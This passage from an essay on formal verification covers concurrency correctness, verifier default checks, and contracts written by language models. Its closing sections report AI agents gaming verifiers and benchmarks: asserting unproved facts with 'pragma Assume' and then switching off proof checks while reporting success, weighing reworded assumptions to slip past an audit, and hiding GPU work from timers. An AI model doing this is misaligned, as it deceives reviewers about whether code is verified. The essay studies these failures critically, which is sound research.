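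Herlihy and Wing proved that a whole system is linearizable exactly when each of its objects is, so one can verify the queue and the token separately. But linearizability doesn't make a series of calls atomic. Even if the counter of failed logins has linearizable operations for reading and adding, two threads can both read 4 and each allow another guess. Preventing this requires a single linearizable operation that reads the counter and adds to it.

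### What linearizability leaves out

A queue whose operations never return is linearizable. Its histories contain only unfinished calls, which the definition allows us to leave out, and the empty sequence that remains breaks no contract. Herlihy and Wing proved that linearizability never forces an operation to wait if its contract allows a result in every state, but this does not guarantee that a particular queue's operations return promptly.

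A specification must therefore require progress separately. An object is wait-free if every call finishes after the calling thread takes finitely many steps. It is lock-free if calls keep finishing as long as threads keep taking steps, which rules out deadlock and livelock but allows a thread to starve.

Linearizability also doesn't preserve hyperproperties such as secrecy. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (Attiya and Enea, 2019) gives an example with three threads. The first pushes 0 onto a stack, the second then pushes 1, and then each pops a value. Once both pushes are done, the third thread pushes 2 and reads a secret bit. If every operation is instantaneous, no scheduler can ensure that the first thread always pops a value equal to the secret bit.

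In one well-known linearizable stack, however, a pop first reads how far the stack extends and then searches downward for a value. A scheduler can pause both pops between these two steps and wait for the secret bit. If the bit is 1, it lets the first thread finish first and pop the 1. If the bit is 0, it lets the second thread take the 1, which leaves 0 for the first. Every such history is linearizable, but the first thread now always pops the secret bit. The scheduler must react to the secret, which is a strong assumption, although real schedules can depend on secrets indirectly through running time.

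### Randomized programs

The order of overlapping operations can also depend on a coin flip. *Linearizable Implementations Do Not Suffice for Randomized Distributed Computation* (Golab, Higham and Woelfel, 2011) gives an example with a register, a shared variable that threads can read and write, which starts at 1. One thread writes 2, flips a fair coin to choose 0 or 2, and writes the outcome. Another thread reads the register once, and the scheduler orders the threads' steps to make the value read as small as possible on average.

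If reads and writes are instantaneous, the lowest average the scheduler can get is 1. A read before both writes returns 1, a read between them returns 2, and a read after them returns 0 or 2 with equal probability. Watching the coin doesn't help the scheduler, because by then the register holds 2 and a read can no longer return 1.

Now suppose the register consists of three bits, b₀, b₁ and b₂, and its value is the position of the lowest 1. To write v, a thread sets bit v to 1 and then clears the bits below it. To read, a thread searches upward until it finds a 1, then goes back down in case a lower bit has become 1 in the meantime. This implementation is linearizable, but the scheduler can do the following:

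1. The reader searches upward, finds that b₀ is 0 and b₁ is 1, and pauses.
2. The writer writes 2, flips the coin and writes the outcome. Now b₀ is 1 if the coin gave 0, and 0 if the coin gave 2.
3. The reader looks at b₀ again. It returns 0 if the coin gave 0, and 1 otherwise.

The average is now ½. Either result is correct by itself, because a read after both writes should return 0 and a read before them should return 1. But the read's place in the sequence now depends on the coin, even though the read began before the flip. The scheduler could fix this schedule in advance, without seeing the coin. If a randomized algorithm relies on bad random outcomes being rare, such a change can make its worst case much more likely.

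In reply, Golab and colleagues proposed **strong linearizability**. It requires choosing a sequence for every history, including unfinished ones, so that when a history grows, operations are only added to the end of its sequence. This fixes the order of past operations before the next coin flip. The three-bit register doesn't meet this requirement. Just before the flip, the write of 2 has finished, and the read can still return 0 or 1. If the chosen sequence puts the read before that write, the read can't return 0, and otherwise it can't return 1, so no choice of sequence works.

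A scheduler that sees each coin flip immediately gains no power when strongly linearizable objects replace atomic ones, and in general no condition weaker than strong linearizability ensures this. Surprisingly, no comparable general condition exists for a weaker scheduler that can't intervene between a coin flip and the same thread's next shared operation.

Attiya and Enea extended strong linearizability to a form of refinement that preserves hyperproperties, including secrecy. But strongly linearizable versions of some objects are slower, or impossible to build from a limited set of basic operations. Even the queue that Herlihy and Wing presented in 1990 isn't strongly linearizable.

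### Proofs about threads

The rely-guarantee method, which Cliff Jones developed in the early 1980s, turns the broken assumption into part of the contract. A thread's rely clause describes the changes that other threads may make, and its guarantee clause describes the changes it may make itself. The proof then has three extra obligations:

- Every assertion in the thread's proof must survive any change that the rely clause allows.
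- Every write by the thread must stay within its guarantee clause.
- Each thread's guarantee clause must fall within every other thread's rely clause.

The old proof of Check still works under the rely clause "nobody changes the secret", but the thread that replaces the secret can't guarantee that. The weaker clause "anybody may change the secret" breaks the loop invariant. The clause "nobody changes the secret while Check holds its lock" works for both threads, provided they use the lock.

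Concurrent separation logic instead divides memory among the threads. Its rule for running two commands in parallel is:

if {P₁} C₁ {Q₁} and {P₂} C₂ {Q₂}, then {P₁ \* P₂} C₁ ∥ C₂ {Q₁ \* Q₂}

The separating conjunction \* ensures that the threads own separate memory, so neither can invalidate the other's proof. Memory that they share belongs to a lock. A thread that takes the lock gains ownership of the memory and can rely on a stated invariant about it, which the thread must restore before releasing the lock.

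For the token, the invariant could be that the array holds some sixteen bytes. If Check reads the array without taking the lock, which is a data race, the proof fails at the first read because Check doesn't own the array. If Check takes the lock separately for each byte, which is an atomicity violation, the proof fails later. Each time Check takes the lock again, the proof can assume only that the array holds some sixteen bytes, so it no longer follows that the earlier positions match.

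The best-known modern version of concurrent separation logic is Iris, a framework for the proof assistant Coq. Its proofs use "ghost" resources, which exist only in the proof and track how threads may change shared state (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*). Proving a single difficult lemma can take an expert days.

In their basic forms, both methods prove only safety. A program whose threads take two locks in opposite orders can have a valid proof in concurrent separation logic and still deadlock.

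### Liveness proofs and IronFleet

A proof that a thread eventually does something has to assume that the thread gets to run, because a scheduler might never schedule it. This is called a fairness assumption. Similarly, a proof that a server answers a request sent over a network has to assume that the request eventually arrives.

IronFleet, one of the verified systems in which Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs, includes such proofs. *IronFleet* (Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues, 2015) presented two programs. IronRSL keeps copies of an application on several machines, and IronKV spreads a table of keys and values across machines. Each machine runs one thread, so the concurrency comes from the machines exchanging messages.

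Dafny, like most verifiers, checks one single-threaded program at a time. The team therefore proved each machine's code correct under the assumption that every round of its main loop is instantaneous. To justify this assumption, they argued that if a machine does all its receiving before all its sending in each round, one can reorder the steps of a real execution until each round is uninterrupted, without changing what any machine sees. Dafny checks that the code obeys this rule, but the argument that the rule is sufficient is only an informal proof sketch.

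The liveness theorem for IronRSL is that a client who keeps sending a request to all the machines eventually receives a reply. The proof is a chain of steps of the form "if A holds, then eventually B holds". Each step typically has three obligations:

1. A stays true until B becomes true.
2. A certain action, performed while A holds, makes B true.
3. The program performs that action infinitely often.

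Suppose machines pass a lock around in a circle. A is "machine 1 holds the lock" and B is "machine 1 has sent the lock to machine 2". The action is "if this machine holds the lock, send it on; otherwise do nothing". A machine can always take this action, so a main loop that takes each of its actions in turn will perform it infinitely often if the loop keeps running. If the loop runs F times per second and takes one of its n actions each time, each action happens F/n times per second, which also gives a time bound.

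The theorem depends on five assumptions about a large enough group of machines. Eventually, their main loops must run at some minimum rate without exhausting memory, messages must arrive within some maximum delay, and packets must not arrive faster than the machines can handle. Their clocks must also be accurate to within some error, and no machine may reach the limits set to prevent integer overflow. Some such assumptions are unavoidable, because no protocol for reaching agreement can guarantee progress under all conditions.

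The liveness proof for IronRSL's protocol took 7,869 lines, and the safety proof took 3,379. IronKV's liveness proof was shorter than its safety proof, at 2,093 lines to 3,998, but it covers only message delivery between machines.

### Weak memory

All these examples assume that the threads' steps happen in a single order that every thread sees. Real processors don't guarantee this. Suppose x and y both start at 0:

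```
thread A             thread B
x := 1               y := 1
a := y               b := x
```

Whatever the order of the four steps, one of the writes comes first, so at least one of a and b should end up as 1. But both can be 0 on ordinary x86 and Arm processors, because each core may delay its write until after its read. Compilers also reorder memory accesses.

This can break the repair of Check that switches a pointer. The replacing thread fills a new array and then switches the pointer, but on an Arm processor another thread may see the new pointer before the new bytes. Check would then compare the guess with whatever bytes the new array held before it was filled. To prevent this, the programmer has to mark the accesses to the pointer with ordering requirements, which both the compiler and the processor must respect.

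A memory model specifies which of these effects a language or processor allows. In languages such as C++ and Java, a program that has no data races and uses only locks and the strictest kind of atomic access behaves as if its threads' steps were interleaved, so ordinary proofs apply. Proving code correct when it uses weaker accesses for speed requires a logic that includes the memory model. Researchers have built such logics on top of Iris, including one for Rust.

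### Language models and concurrent code

Most coding benchmarks test programs with a single thread. *CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) tests 23 models on 115 Java concurrency problems, 43 from a textbook and 72 variations on them. Instead of running tests, it checks the programs with Java Pathfinder, a model checker that explores every interleaving of a program's threads up to a set depth, here ten times that of a reference solution. The problems also limit the numbers of threads and loop iterations to keep the search feasible.

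The checker found deadlocks, races and other faults in the models' programs. The researchers validated its findings by hand and report 92% precision. They also found that CodeBLEU, a common score based on similarity to a reference program, does not reliably show whether concurrent code is correct.

A program passes if it compiles and the checker reports no error. The checker looks for errors that include deadlock, races, starvation, uncaught exceptions and the use of only one thread, but not wrong results. A program that coordinates its threads correctly but computes the wrong answer could therefore pass, which is the opposite of the gap in Check's contract.

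Recent results for proofs are much stronger. Kan and colleagues gave a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 one lemma at a time, with up to thirty attempts at each. The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules of Iris and all 217 lemmas in a safety proof for parts of Rust's standard library, including the lock types `Mutex` and `RwLock`. The setup rejected any attempt that skipped a proof, added an axiom or altered a lemma. Earlier systems, tested mostly on sequential programs, had proved between 12% and 48% of their targets.

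Experts had already written the definitions and lemma statements, so the agent did not have to work out what a concurrent program should guarantee or which invariant its locks should protect. The Iris library's proofs have also been online for years, and the model may have seen many of them in training. Another 72 lemmas, from an unfinished Lean version of Iris, are somewhat better evidence because nobody had yet ported them to Lean, although Coq versions existed.

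The Rust lemmas also concern only safety. They help show that safe code can use a `Mutex` without causing a data race or corrupting memory. Two threads can still deadlock if they take two such locks in opposite orders.

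## What does a verifier check when the contract gives only inputs and results?

A verifier usually checks several things that the contract doesn't mention. For example, if each faulty version of Check keeps the original contract about lengths and results, Dafny by default rejects the version that loops forever and the version that copies the guess over the secret. But it accepts a version that prints the guess on the screen and the ordinary version, whose running time reveals the secret.

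### Six verifiers compared

Other tools would accept and reject different versions. In the table below, "default" means the tool checks the property unless someone turns the check off, "request" means the programmer has to add a clause or an option, and "no" means the tool has no clause for it. A programmer can still model a missing property by hand, as the `TimeM` type in Lean does with steps. The Frama-C column covers WP, the component that proves contracts, except for information flow, which a separate analysis checks.

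| | Dafny | Verus | Lean 4 | SPARK | Frama-C | Kani |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination | default | default | default | default for functions | given a `loop variant` | request, loops only |
| Overflow | default | default | no | default | request | default |
| Frames | default | default | default | default for parameters | request | default |
| Data races | request | default | default | default | no | no |
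| Running time | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Memory use | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| External effects | request, printing only | no | default | request | no | no |
| Information flow | no | no | no | request | request | no |

These are the switches:

| Tool | Turns a default off | Requests an extra check |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | `decreases *` (termination); `{:axiom}` or `{:verify false}` (a whole method) | `{:concurrent}`, `--track-print-effects` |
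| Verus | `exec_allows_no_decreases_clause` (termination); `external_body` (a whole function body) | |
| Lean 4 | `partial` (termination); `@[extern]` (replaces the function with C code) | |
| SPARK | `pragma Assume` (one fact); `SPARK_Mode => Off` (a stretch of code) | `Always_Terminates` for procedures, `Global`, `Depends` |
| Frama-C | `terminates \false` (termination) | `-wp-rte`, `assigns`, `\from` |
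| Kani | `--no-overflow-checks` (overflow) | `loop_decreases` |

Lean's ordinary integers can't overflow, but its fixed-width types wrap around without an error, so the 8-bit Check would compile. Dafny's integers are also unbounded, so a programmer who wants bytes defines a type restricted to 0 to 255, and Dafny then requires a proof that every value stays in that range. Verus' *Proving Absence of Overflow* describes a similar check on machine integers.

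Without annotations, Kani unrolls each loop up to a bound and reports a failure if the loop might continue past it. If the programmer supplies a loop invariant but no measure, Kani prints a warning and proves only partial correctness. According to Delmas and colleagues, Kani doesn't check whether recursive functions terminate. It also assumes a single thread, though the Rust compiler rules out data races in safe code.

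Two tools can also give the same clause different meanings. According to Dafny's reference manual, a method that may not modify an array may not write to it, even if it restores the old value afterwards. The `assigns` clause in Frama-C's contract language allows such temporary writes. Under an `assigns` clause that permits no changes, a version of Check could therefore fill the secret with zeros, do its comparison on a private copy, and put the secret back. This is harmless with one thread, but if a second thread handles another login while the secret is all zeros, the service would accept sixteen zero bytes as a token.

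Dafny's defaults also restrict writing much more than reading. A method without a `reads` clause may read any memory, so Check could read other users' tokens.

AdaCore's *Subprogram Contracts* gives an unusually exact statement of what a SPARK proof covers. Every execution of a verified subprogram ends in one of four ways:

- It returns normally and satisfies the postcondition.
- It raises an exception that the contract permits.
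- It runs out of stack or heap.
- It never finishes, if the contract allows that.

All of this assumes the tools work. Nobody has proved Dafny's standard verifier or compiler correct, and Nezamabadi and colleagues note that researchers have found soundness bugs in both.

### Requirements for a language and requirements for a program

Verifiers commonly check termination, overflow and frames by default, but no tool has a default for running time or memory use. The difficulty of the proofs only partly explains this difference. Almost every function should terminate, keep its numbers in range and leave unrelated memory alone, so a language designer can impose these requirements on all programs without making contracts longer. Exceptions, such as a server's main loop or a hash function that wraps on purpose, need a keyword that a reviewer can search for.

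No such rule would work for running time. Any fixed time limit would be too short for a video encoder or far too long for Check. Similarly, the two arguments of Check have the same type, and only someone who knows the login service can say that one is secret and that the result may reveal whether they match.

Delmas and colleagues describe a requirement of this kind in Firecracker, whose rate limiter must stop a virtual machine from exceeding its configured bandwidth in any one-second interval. To check this, the developers replaced the system clock with one that can return any non-decreasing sequence of times. Kani found a rounding error that let a virtual machine exceed its budget by up to 0.01% if requests arrived at particular moments. No default check could have found the error, because the limit is a setting of that one system.

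The boundary between the two kinds of requirement can move, though. A default is feasible if most functions can satisfy a strict setting. "No external effects" is such a setting, and Lean's types apply it to every function that doesn't return an `IO` type. The strictest time budget, however, is zero, which no function can satisfy. Secrecy can have a default in a narrow field. The Kyber verification treated inputs as secret unless somebody labeled them public, but somebody still has to get those labels right.

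### SWE-Proof

One person has to write the requirements specific to a program, and another has to read them. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a language model writes formal specifications for real software. The study started from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from Python projects, each with hidden tests for the fix. For every issue, a pipeline of AI agents wrote a formal specification of the correct behavior, an implementation that a verifier accepts, and a translation of the buggy code that the verifier must reject. The specifications came in three versions, for Nagini (a Python verifier), Velvet (a verifier built in Lean) and Lean itself.

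In one of the issues, the plotting library matplotlib cuts off a histogram at the edge. The specification requires the plot's bounding box to contain every point and each of its four sides to touch a point. Without the second requirement, an enormous box would satisfy the specification.

The pipeline used axioms to describe the functions that a fix calls but leaves unchanged, rather than verifying those functions. The verifier accepts axioms without proof, but the pipeline tested each one against the real function. Other agents then checked every specification by looking for correct code that it rejected or incorrect code that it accepted.

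Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since overtaken, then tried to resolve the issues. The figures for formal specifications are averages over the three verifiers:

| What the model had | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| The issue only | 85.0% |
| The issue and a verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 84.8% |
| The issue and the location of the fix | 88.2% |
| The issue, a verifier and a correct specification | 95.1% |

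A correct specification helped a great deal, and only about three of the ten points gained came from knowing where to make the change. A specification the model wrote for itself didn't help.

In a separate test, the model received only the issue and the repository and had to write both a specification and a program that met it. Three language models then checked the specifications for faults. On average, 56% of the specifications passed (46.0% for Nagini, 60.0% for Velvet and 61.4% for Lean). The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was a specification that was correct for the functions it described but omitted part of what the issue required. In 13.1% of cases, the intended behavior would have violated the specification. Ma and colleagues call the auditors' verdicts evidence rather than proof, so the exact rate is uncertain.

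The audit checked only whether a specification captured the change that the issue called for, not whether it included a time budget or a list of secrets. When the pipeline was extended to 266 larger tasks, it failed on 22 of them with every verifier, because the changes had no effect that preconditions and postconditions can capture. Most of these changes only renamed or moved code, but some affected side effects or internal data structures. If a strong model often omits part of what a function should return, it probably won't reliably supply less familiar clauses, such as time budgets or lists of secrets.

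### Longer contracts

The correct specifications are long. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, compared those in SWE-Proof with those in DafnyBench, a collection of programs that people wrote in Dafny, many of them textbook algorithms:

| Median per task | DafnyBench | SWE-Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of specification | 16 | 117 |
| Preconditions | 1 | 4 |
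| Postconditions | 2 | 8 |

The benchmarks use different languages, so the line counts aren't strictly comparable, but the number of clauses also rises fourfold. The comparison with the code is more troubling. The fixes in SWE-bench Verified change an average of 14 lines, so a reviewer who trusts the verifier checks 117 lines of logic instead of 14 lines of Python. This comparison is a little unfair to the specification, because judging a 14-line change also requires reading the code around it. Still, verification is usually supposed to let reviewers read a short statement instead of a long program, and for small repairs it often doesn't.

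A fuller contract may justify the extra reading because nobody has checked what a contract omits. Ma and colleagues had auditors write new tests for patches that had passed all the hidden tests. A patch failed if it differed from the official fix on some input. The success rate fell from 85.0% to 58.2%, so nearly a third of the passing patches failed. Some of these may have been acceptable alternatives to the official fix, but even if only half were wrong, a lot of wrong code had passed its tests.

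Plain language doesn't seem to be a substitute for logic, though it is easier to read. When the model received a correct specification in structured English, its patches passed the hidden tests 97.8% of the time, slightly more often than with the formal versions. After the same kind of audit, the rate fell to 80.0%. With formal specifications, a verifier did the checking and the rate fell by only about one point. The two figures come from different checks, so the method may explain part of the contrast.

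The case against fuller contracts is that a reviewer may skim a long one, and that any added clause can be wrong. I think a wrong clause is less serious in some cases than in others. A new postcondition can only make the verifier reject more programs, so it can't let through a bug that the old contract would have caught. If it is wrong, correct code fails to verify, and somebody will investigate. A new precondition can make the verifier accept more programs, because they no longer have to handle the inputs it excludes. A false axiom is worse, since it may allow a proof of anything. A reviewer with limited time should therefore start with the preconditions and axioms.

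This argument has a gap when one model writes both the code and the contract. If the model misread the request, the code may satisfy the wrong postcondition, and the proof will still succeed. Neither study measured how often human reviewers miss a fault in a specification of 16 or 117 lines.

### Standard profiles

A middle course is to bundle the clauses that suit most functions under one name, so that the contract lists only the decisions particular to the program. With such a profile, a full contract for Check might be:

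```
Check(secret, guess) returns result
  requires  length(secret) = 16 and length(guess) = 16
  ensures   result = true if and only if
            secret[k] = guess[k] for every k from 0 to 15
  profile   quiet      (terminates, no overflow, modifies nothing,
                        no external effects)
  secret    secret, except whether it equals guess
  timing    constant-time
  cost      at most 60 steps
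```

The profile adds one line to the contract. A reviewer has to learn what that line means only once, but still has to think about the last three lines each time.

Dafny has an experimental feature of this kind, `{:autocontracts}`. Dafny's *Attributes* explains that if a programmer marks a class with it and defines when an object is valid, Dafny adds standard clauses to every method. These clauses require the object to be valid before and after each call and let the method modify only the object's own memory, which may grow only by new allocations. For the token store, this would supply most of the dynamic frame that the programmer would otherwise have to write.

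The best evidence for profiles comes from default checks, which amount to a profile that nobody has to request. The developer of the time library Hifitime had little experience of formal verification when he wrote 11 small programs that call the library's functions on arbitrary inputs. The programs had no postconditions, so Kani checked only for overflow and other causes of a crash. Delmas and colleagues report that these checks exposed eight categories of bug that 78 existing tests had missed. Later work added postconditions to 84 functions and proved properties such as a − a = 0 for durations. Starting with the standard checks and adding contracts afterwards worked well there, but this is one library and nobody tried the opposite order.

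A profile can't replace the postcondition. In Philipp's SPARK project, the agent that implemented the SSH protocol swapped two of the values used to derive the encryption keys. The prover discharged every proof obligation, because the obligations covered only run-time errors, and the initial handshake with another SSH program succeeded. The first encrypted packet failed because the two sides had different keys.

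A profile also has to be hard to omit by accident. Dafny accepts attributes with any name and doesn't check whether they suit the code they are attached to, so misspellings may go unnoticed, according to its documentation. A programmer who types `{:autocontract}` instead of `{:autocontracts}` may get none of the standard clauses and no warning.

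## Which omissions matter most when an optimizing model writes the code?

A gap in a contract does no harm until somebody writes code that takes advantage of it or stumbles into it. An optimizing model is a language model that somebody has trained, or repeatedly sampled, to score well on a measured target. There are three routes from a gap in the contract to a bug in such a model's code:

- The gap makes acceptance cheaper. If Check's contract only required the arrays to be equal whenever the result is true, a version that always returns false would need no loop and no invariant.
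- The gap lets the code score better on another target, such as speed, and the verifier doesn't object.
- Nothing rewards the missing property, and nothing rewards violating it either. The model neglects it, or gets it right by habit.

More optimization should make the first two routes more common, but neglect should stay about as common as it is in the code the model learned from.

### Cheaper acceptance

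In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 618 programming tasks in Dafny. Each task had a fixed contract and an empty body to fill in. The reward was 1 if Dafny verified the program, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. A filter gave 0 to any program that changed the contract or used a known command for skipping proofs.

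On 265 other tasks, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Since unverified programs could earn 0.1, Dafny verified between 53% and 58% of the programs. Tan then read the model's answers to the five tasks the run had logged. The postcondition for a task about packing cowbells required only that the result not be negative, and the model returned 0. Another task was to compute the remaining area of a farm, and its contract included a helper function that did exactly that, so the model called the helper.

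The cowbell shortcut is worse than the farm one. The farm program returns the right area, so it is correct for anyone who needs that number, but it spoils the experiment, which was supposed to teach the model to write algorithms. The cowbell program is useless to everyone. It passed for the same reason that an empty list satisfied a benchmark's sorting contract, and the filter couldn't catch it because the model hadn't changed the contract.

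Five tasks are too few to tell how much of the improvement came from shortcuts. Tan had another model rate 2,334 tasks and kept 1,149. In a later run on those tasks, the model could read Dafny's error messages and try up to four times, and the share of verified programs rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The filter also removed easy tasks, so the difference between 58% and 31% doesn't measure the effect of shortcuts either.

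Agents can find such shortcuts without any training. In Philipp's project, the agent could not prove some obligations for the encryption scheme ML-KEM, so it declared them true with `pragma Assume` and reported success. After Philipp noticed and forbade this in the agent's instructions, the agent began excluding code from proof in many places with `SPARK_Mode => Off`. Banning that setting automatically would have been wrong, because some code, such as network socket code, legitimately needs it. The same problem arose in AlphaVerus and VeruSyn.

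If the model also writes the contract, it can write a weak one. In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write contracts for existing programs and rewarded them for ruling out wrong answers. For a function that returns the largest element of an array, one test pairs the array [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] with the wrong answer 100. A contract that only requires the result to be at least as large as every element accepts 100, and rejects just one of the paper's four sample pairs. A contract that also requires the result to be in the array rejects three. Compared with training on worked examples, this reward improved a 7-billion-parameter model's verification rate by 50% and its rejection of wrong answers by 26% on a benchmark unlike the training data.

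But testing a contract with wrong answers can only reveal gaps in what it requires of answers. The early-exit Check and the constant-time one return the same answer for every input, so no such test can distinguish a contract that requires constant time from one that doesn't.

Ma and colleagues made honesty part of the reward. In their training environment, an audit compares the submitted contract with the original and searches for unproved assumptions. Its verdict outranks the verifier's:

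| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Verified, with the contract unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Verified after a change to the contract | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Contains an unproved assumption | −2 or lower |

At the start of training on DafnyBench, 10% to 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on the model's size. Most of these failures were probably careless, since the models had not yet been rewarded for changing a contract. For the largest model, the failure rate fell to nearly zero, while the share of unseen code-generation tasks it solved with a valid proof rose from 66.1% to 93.5%.

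One training task had a contract that no program could satisfy. The model worked this out and inserted an assumption, which passed the verifier but drew a penalty from the audit. On its next turn, it considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass the audit. The audit looks for a list of known constructs, so it can miss any that aren't listed. The reward also covers only what the verifier reports, which includes termination and memory safety but not running time, memory use or information flow.

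### Selecting for speed

Suppose a model has to make Check faster, and the benchmark times it on random guesses. The early-exit version reaches position k only if all k earlier positions match, which has a probability of 1/256ᵏ. On average it examines

1 + 1/256 + 1/256² + … + 1/256¹⁵ ≈ 1.004

pairs of bytes, and the constant-time version always examines 16. In the simple cost model used earlier, that comes to about 4 steps against 52. Even when the guess is right, the early exit takes 51 steps, so it is never slower. Both versions meet the contract, and a search that keeps the fastest verified version will keep the one that leaks the secret.

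The verifier may also push the model toward the early-exit version, because its proof needs only byte comparisons. The proof of the constant-time version requires facts about OR and XOR, which are often harder for automatic solvers to handle.

This is an inference from arithmetic, and it depends on the benchmark. If nine guesses in ten are right, as they might be in an ordinary login service, the early exit examines 14.5 pairs on average and saves only 9%. If the benchmark times a whole login that takes a millisecond, a saving of perhaps 15 nanoseconds would be too small to detect. A better optimizer might also compare all sixteen bytes at once, which many processors can do in a few instructions. That version would be fast and would have no early exit to leak information.

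The closest measurements concern programs that models write for graphics processors to speed up machine learning. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes training a model to make such programs faster. The benchmark timed only work in the processor's main queue, and 82 of 250 generated programs (32.8%) put work in extra queues, which produced an apparent 18-fold speedup. Other generated programs reduced the size of the task.

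*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports that agents hid work from the timer, stored results between runs, or tampered with the test environment. One defense is to move the data by 256 bytes before each run, so a program can't recognize an old input by its address. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of cheating. In one, the program contains an optimized branch that never runs, and the standard routine computes the result.

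These programs only seemed faster, but the early exit in Check really is faster. *SpecBench* (2026) counts an optimization as a hack if it improves a public measurement without improving a private one. The early exit would also be faster on any hidden set of random guesses, so by that definition it is a hack only if the private measurement includes the leak. Measuring speed more accurately doesn't catch the leak either. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) installs each generated program in a real serving system and measures the delay a user would experience and the accuracy of the output, so hidden work either shows up as delay or makes the output wrong. A similar test of Check would confirm that the early exit is fast and correct.

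So the experiments with graphics processors show that models exploit whatever a speed test fails to measure, but not that they trade secrecy for speed. Compilers provide better evidence on that point. They optimize real speed or size and may change anything except a program's results. Schneider and colleagues found that compilers had introduced timing leaks into several cryptographic libraries written to avoid such leaks.

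### Neglect

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used a published method to have Claude Opus 4.7 solve simple programming problems via Dafny. On one benchmark, Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 programs. But only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a function or predicate in the separate specification file.

That last figure sounds worse than it is. Vempaty and colleagues point out that a postcondition such as "the result is 2x" can be good without referring to any other file, and that a postcondition can refer to another file and still be trivial. It matters more that 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition at all. For those, Dafny had checked properties such as termination and array bounds, but nothing about the result.

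The model probably wasn't cheating. It may have followed a worked example in the method's prompt. The example's main function has no postcondition, only test cases that Dafny checks when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but didn't test it with a different prompt. Most of the programs, 1,519, passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, but only 1,270 passed a stricter set. At least 355 of the 1,625 accepted programs, more than a fifth, therefore failed the stricter tests.

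They also built a system that rejects any component whose postcondition doesn't refer to the specification. Of the programs it fully verified, 11.5% on one Rust benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. Some of those failures may come from the translation to Rust or from the tests themselves, but referring to a specification doesn't guarantee that the specification is right.

Philipp's collection of security software contains similar mistakes. Agents wrote the code behind 44,241 of its 49,280 proof obligations (the rest belong to a hash map written by a person). Every proof passed despite swapped values in the SSH key derivation and an encoder that was right for only one version of FrodoKEM. Neither mistake made anything faster or easier to prove. The agent simply made errors that no obligation covered.

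The agent would not have addressed timing either if Philipp had not made it a test the agent had to pass. He doesn't expect an agent to establish a property it gets no feedback on. His paper lists constant-time tests for AES, ML-KEM, FrodoKEM and two elliptic-curve schemes, but none for the signature scheme ML-DSA, which also uses a secret key.

An older case shows how neglect and speed can combine. In *ZeroLeak* (2023), researchers asked GPT-4, a model now long out of date, to implement the cipher AES. The model used lookup tables, an old technique for making AES fast, and the table addresses depended on the secret. A leakage detector found 11 leaking lines in the encryption functions and 18 in two decryption functions. Nobody had rewarded this model for the speed of its AES code, so it had presumably picked up an optimization that people had made years before. When the researchers gave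 it the detector's findings, it removed the leaks from four functions.

### Don't human programmers make the same omissions?

People make these mistakes too. They wrote the secret-dependent division in Kyber and the early exits in many password checks. Even careful programmers have to leave some leaks unaddressed. *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* (2025) notes that running time can also depend on secrets through changes in the processor's clock frequency, which the usual constant-time rules do not cover. Whether this matters depends on the hardware and the level of security required. None of the studies above compares how often models and people make such mistakes.

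A model makes many more attempts than a programmer. Tan's training run called the verifier about 200,000 times, or roughly 300 times per training task. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of containing a shortcut that the verifier accepts, a programmer who writes three versions has about a 3% chance of producing one, while a model that makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance.

The training method then selects for the shortcut. Tan's method draws eight attempts at each task and rewards each one relative to the group:

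advantage = (reward − group's average) / group's standard deviation

If one attempt scores 1 by taking a shortcut and the other seven score 0, its advantage is about 2.6. If four of the eight attempts succeed without a shortcut, each has an advantage of only 1. The shortcut is therefore reinforced most strongly on tasks that the model can't yet solve. *Kevin* (2025) reports this from training a model to write programs for graphics processors. An early version based on a small model often copied the reference code, and those copies were probably the only attempts that scored above 0. A larger model did this less, but it still tended to optimize trivial operations and leave those that took the most computation unchanged.

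Training also changes weights that the model uses for every task, so a shortcut that works on one task can spread to others. A human programmer who gets away with returning 0 in a trivial program is unlikely to try the same thing in payroll software.

I find this reply convincing for shortcuts and for speed, where something rewards the violation. It doesn't apply to neglect, where nothing selects for the violation. If a model leaves out a rule about timing because most of its training data did, the objection is right, and the main difference is that models write far more code than people do.

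Selection also favors any property that somebody measures. The audit by Ma and colleagues nearly eliminated a fault that had affected up to 45% of submissions, a result that coding guidelines rarely achieve.

### Ranking the omissions

Four things determine how urgent a gap is: whether violating the property pays, whether ordinary tests would reveal the violation, how bad and how permanent the harm is, and how much it costs to close the gap. One can combine them as

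priority = (chance of a violation × chance that tests miss it × harm) / cost of closing the gap

A reward for the violation raises the first factor. Nobody has measured these quantities for real projects, so the formula gives only a rough order, and the entries below are judgments:

| Missing from the contract | Does a violation pay? | Do tests reveal it? | Worst harm | Cost of closing the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
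| Part of the postcondition | Yes, the proof gets easier | Often | Wrong results | Somebody has to write and read it |
| Termination | Yes, an endless loop replaces a proof | Usually, because the test hangs | A stalled program | Low |
| Absence of overflow | A little, there is less to prove | Rarely | Wrong results or corrupted memory | Low |
| Frame | Sometimes | Sometimes | Lost data | Low |
| Limits on time and memory | Yes, if slow code is easier to prove | Only with large or hostile inputs | An outage | High for a proof, low for a benchmark |
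| Limits on external effects | Rarely | Rarely | Secrets sent to strangers | Medium |
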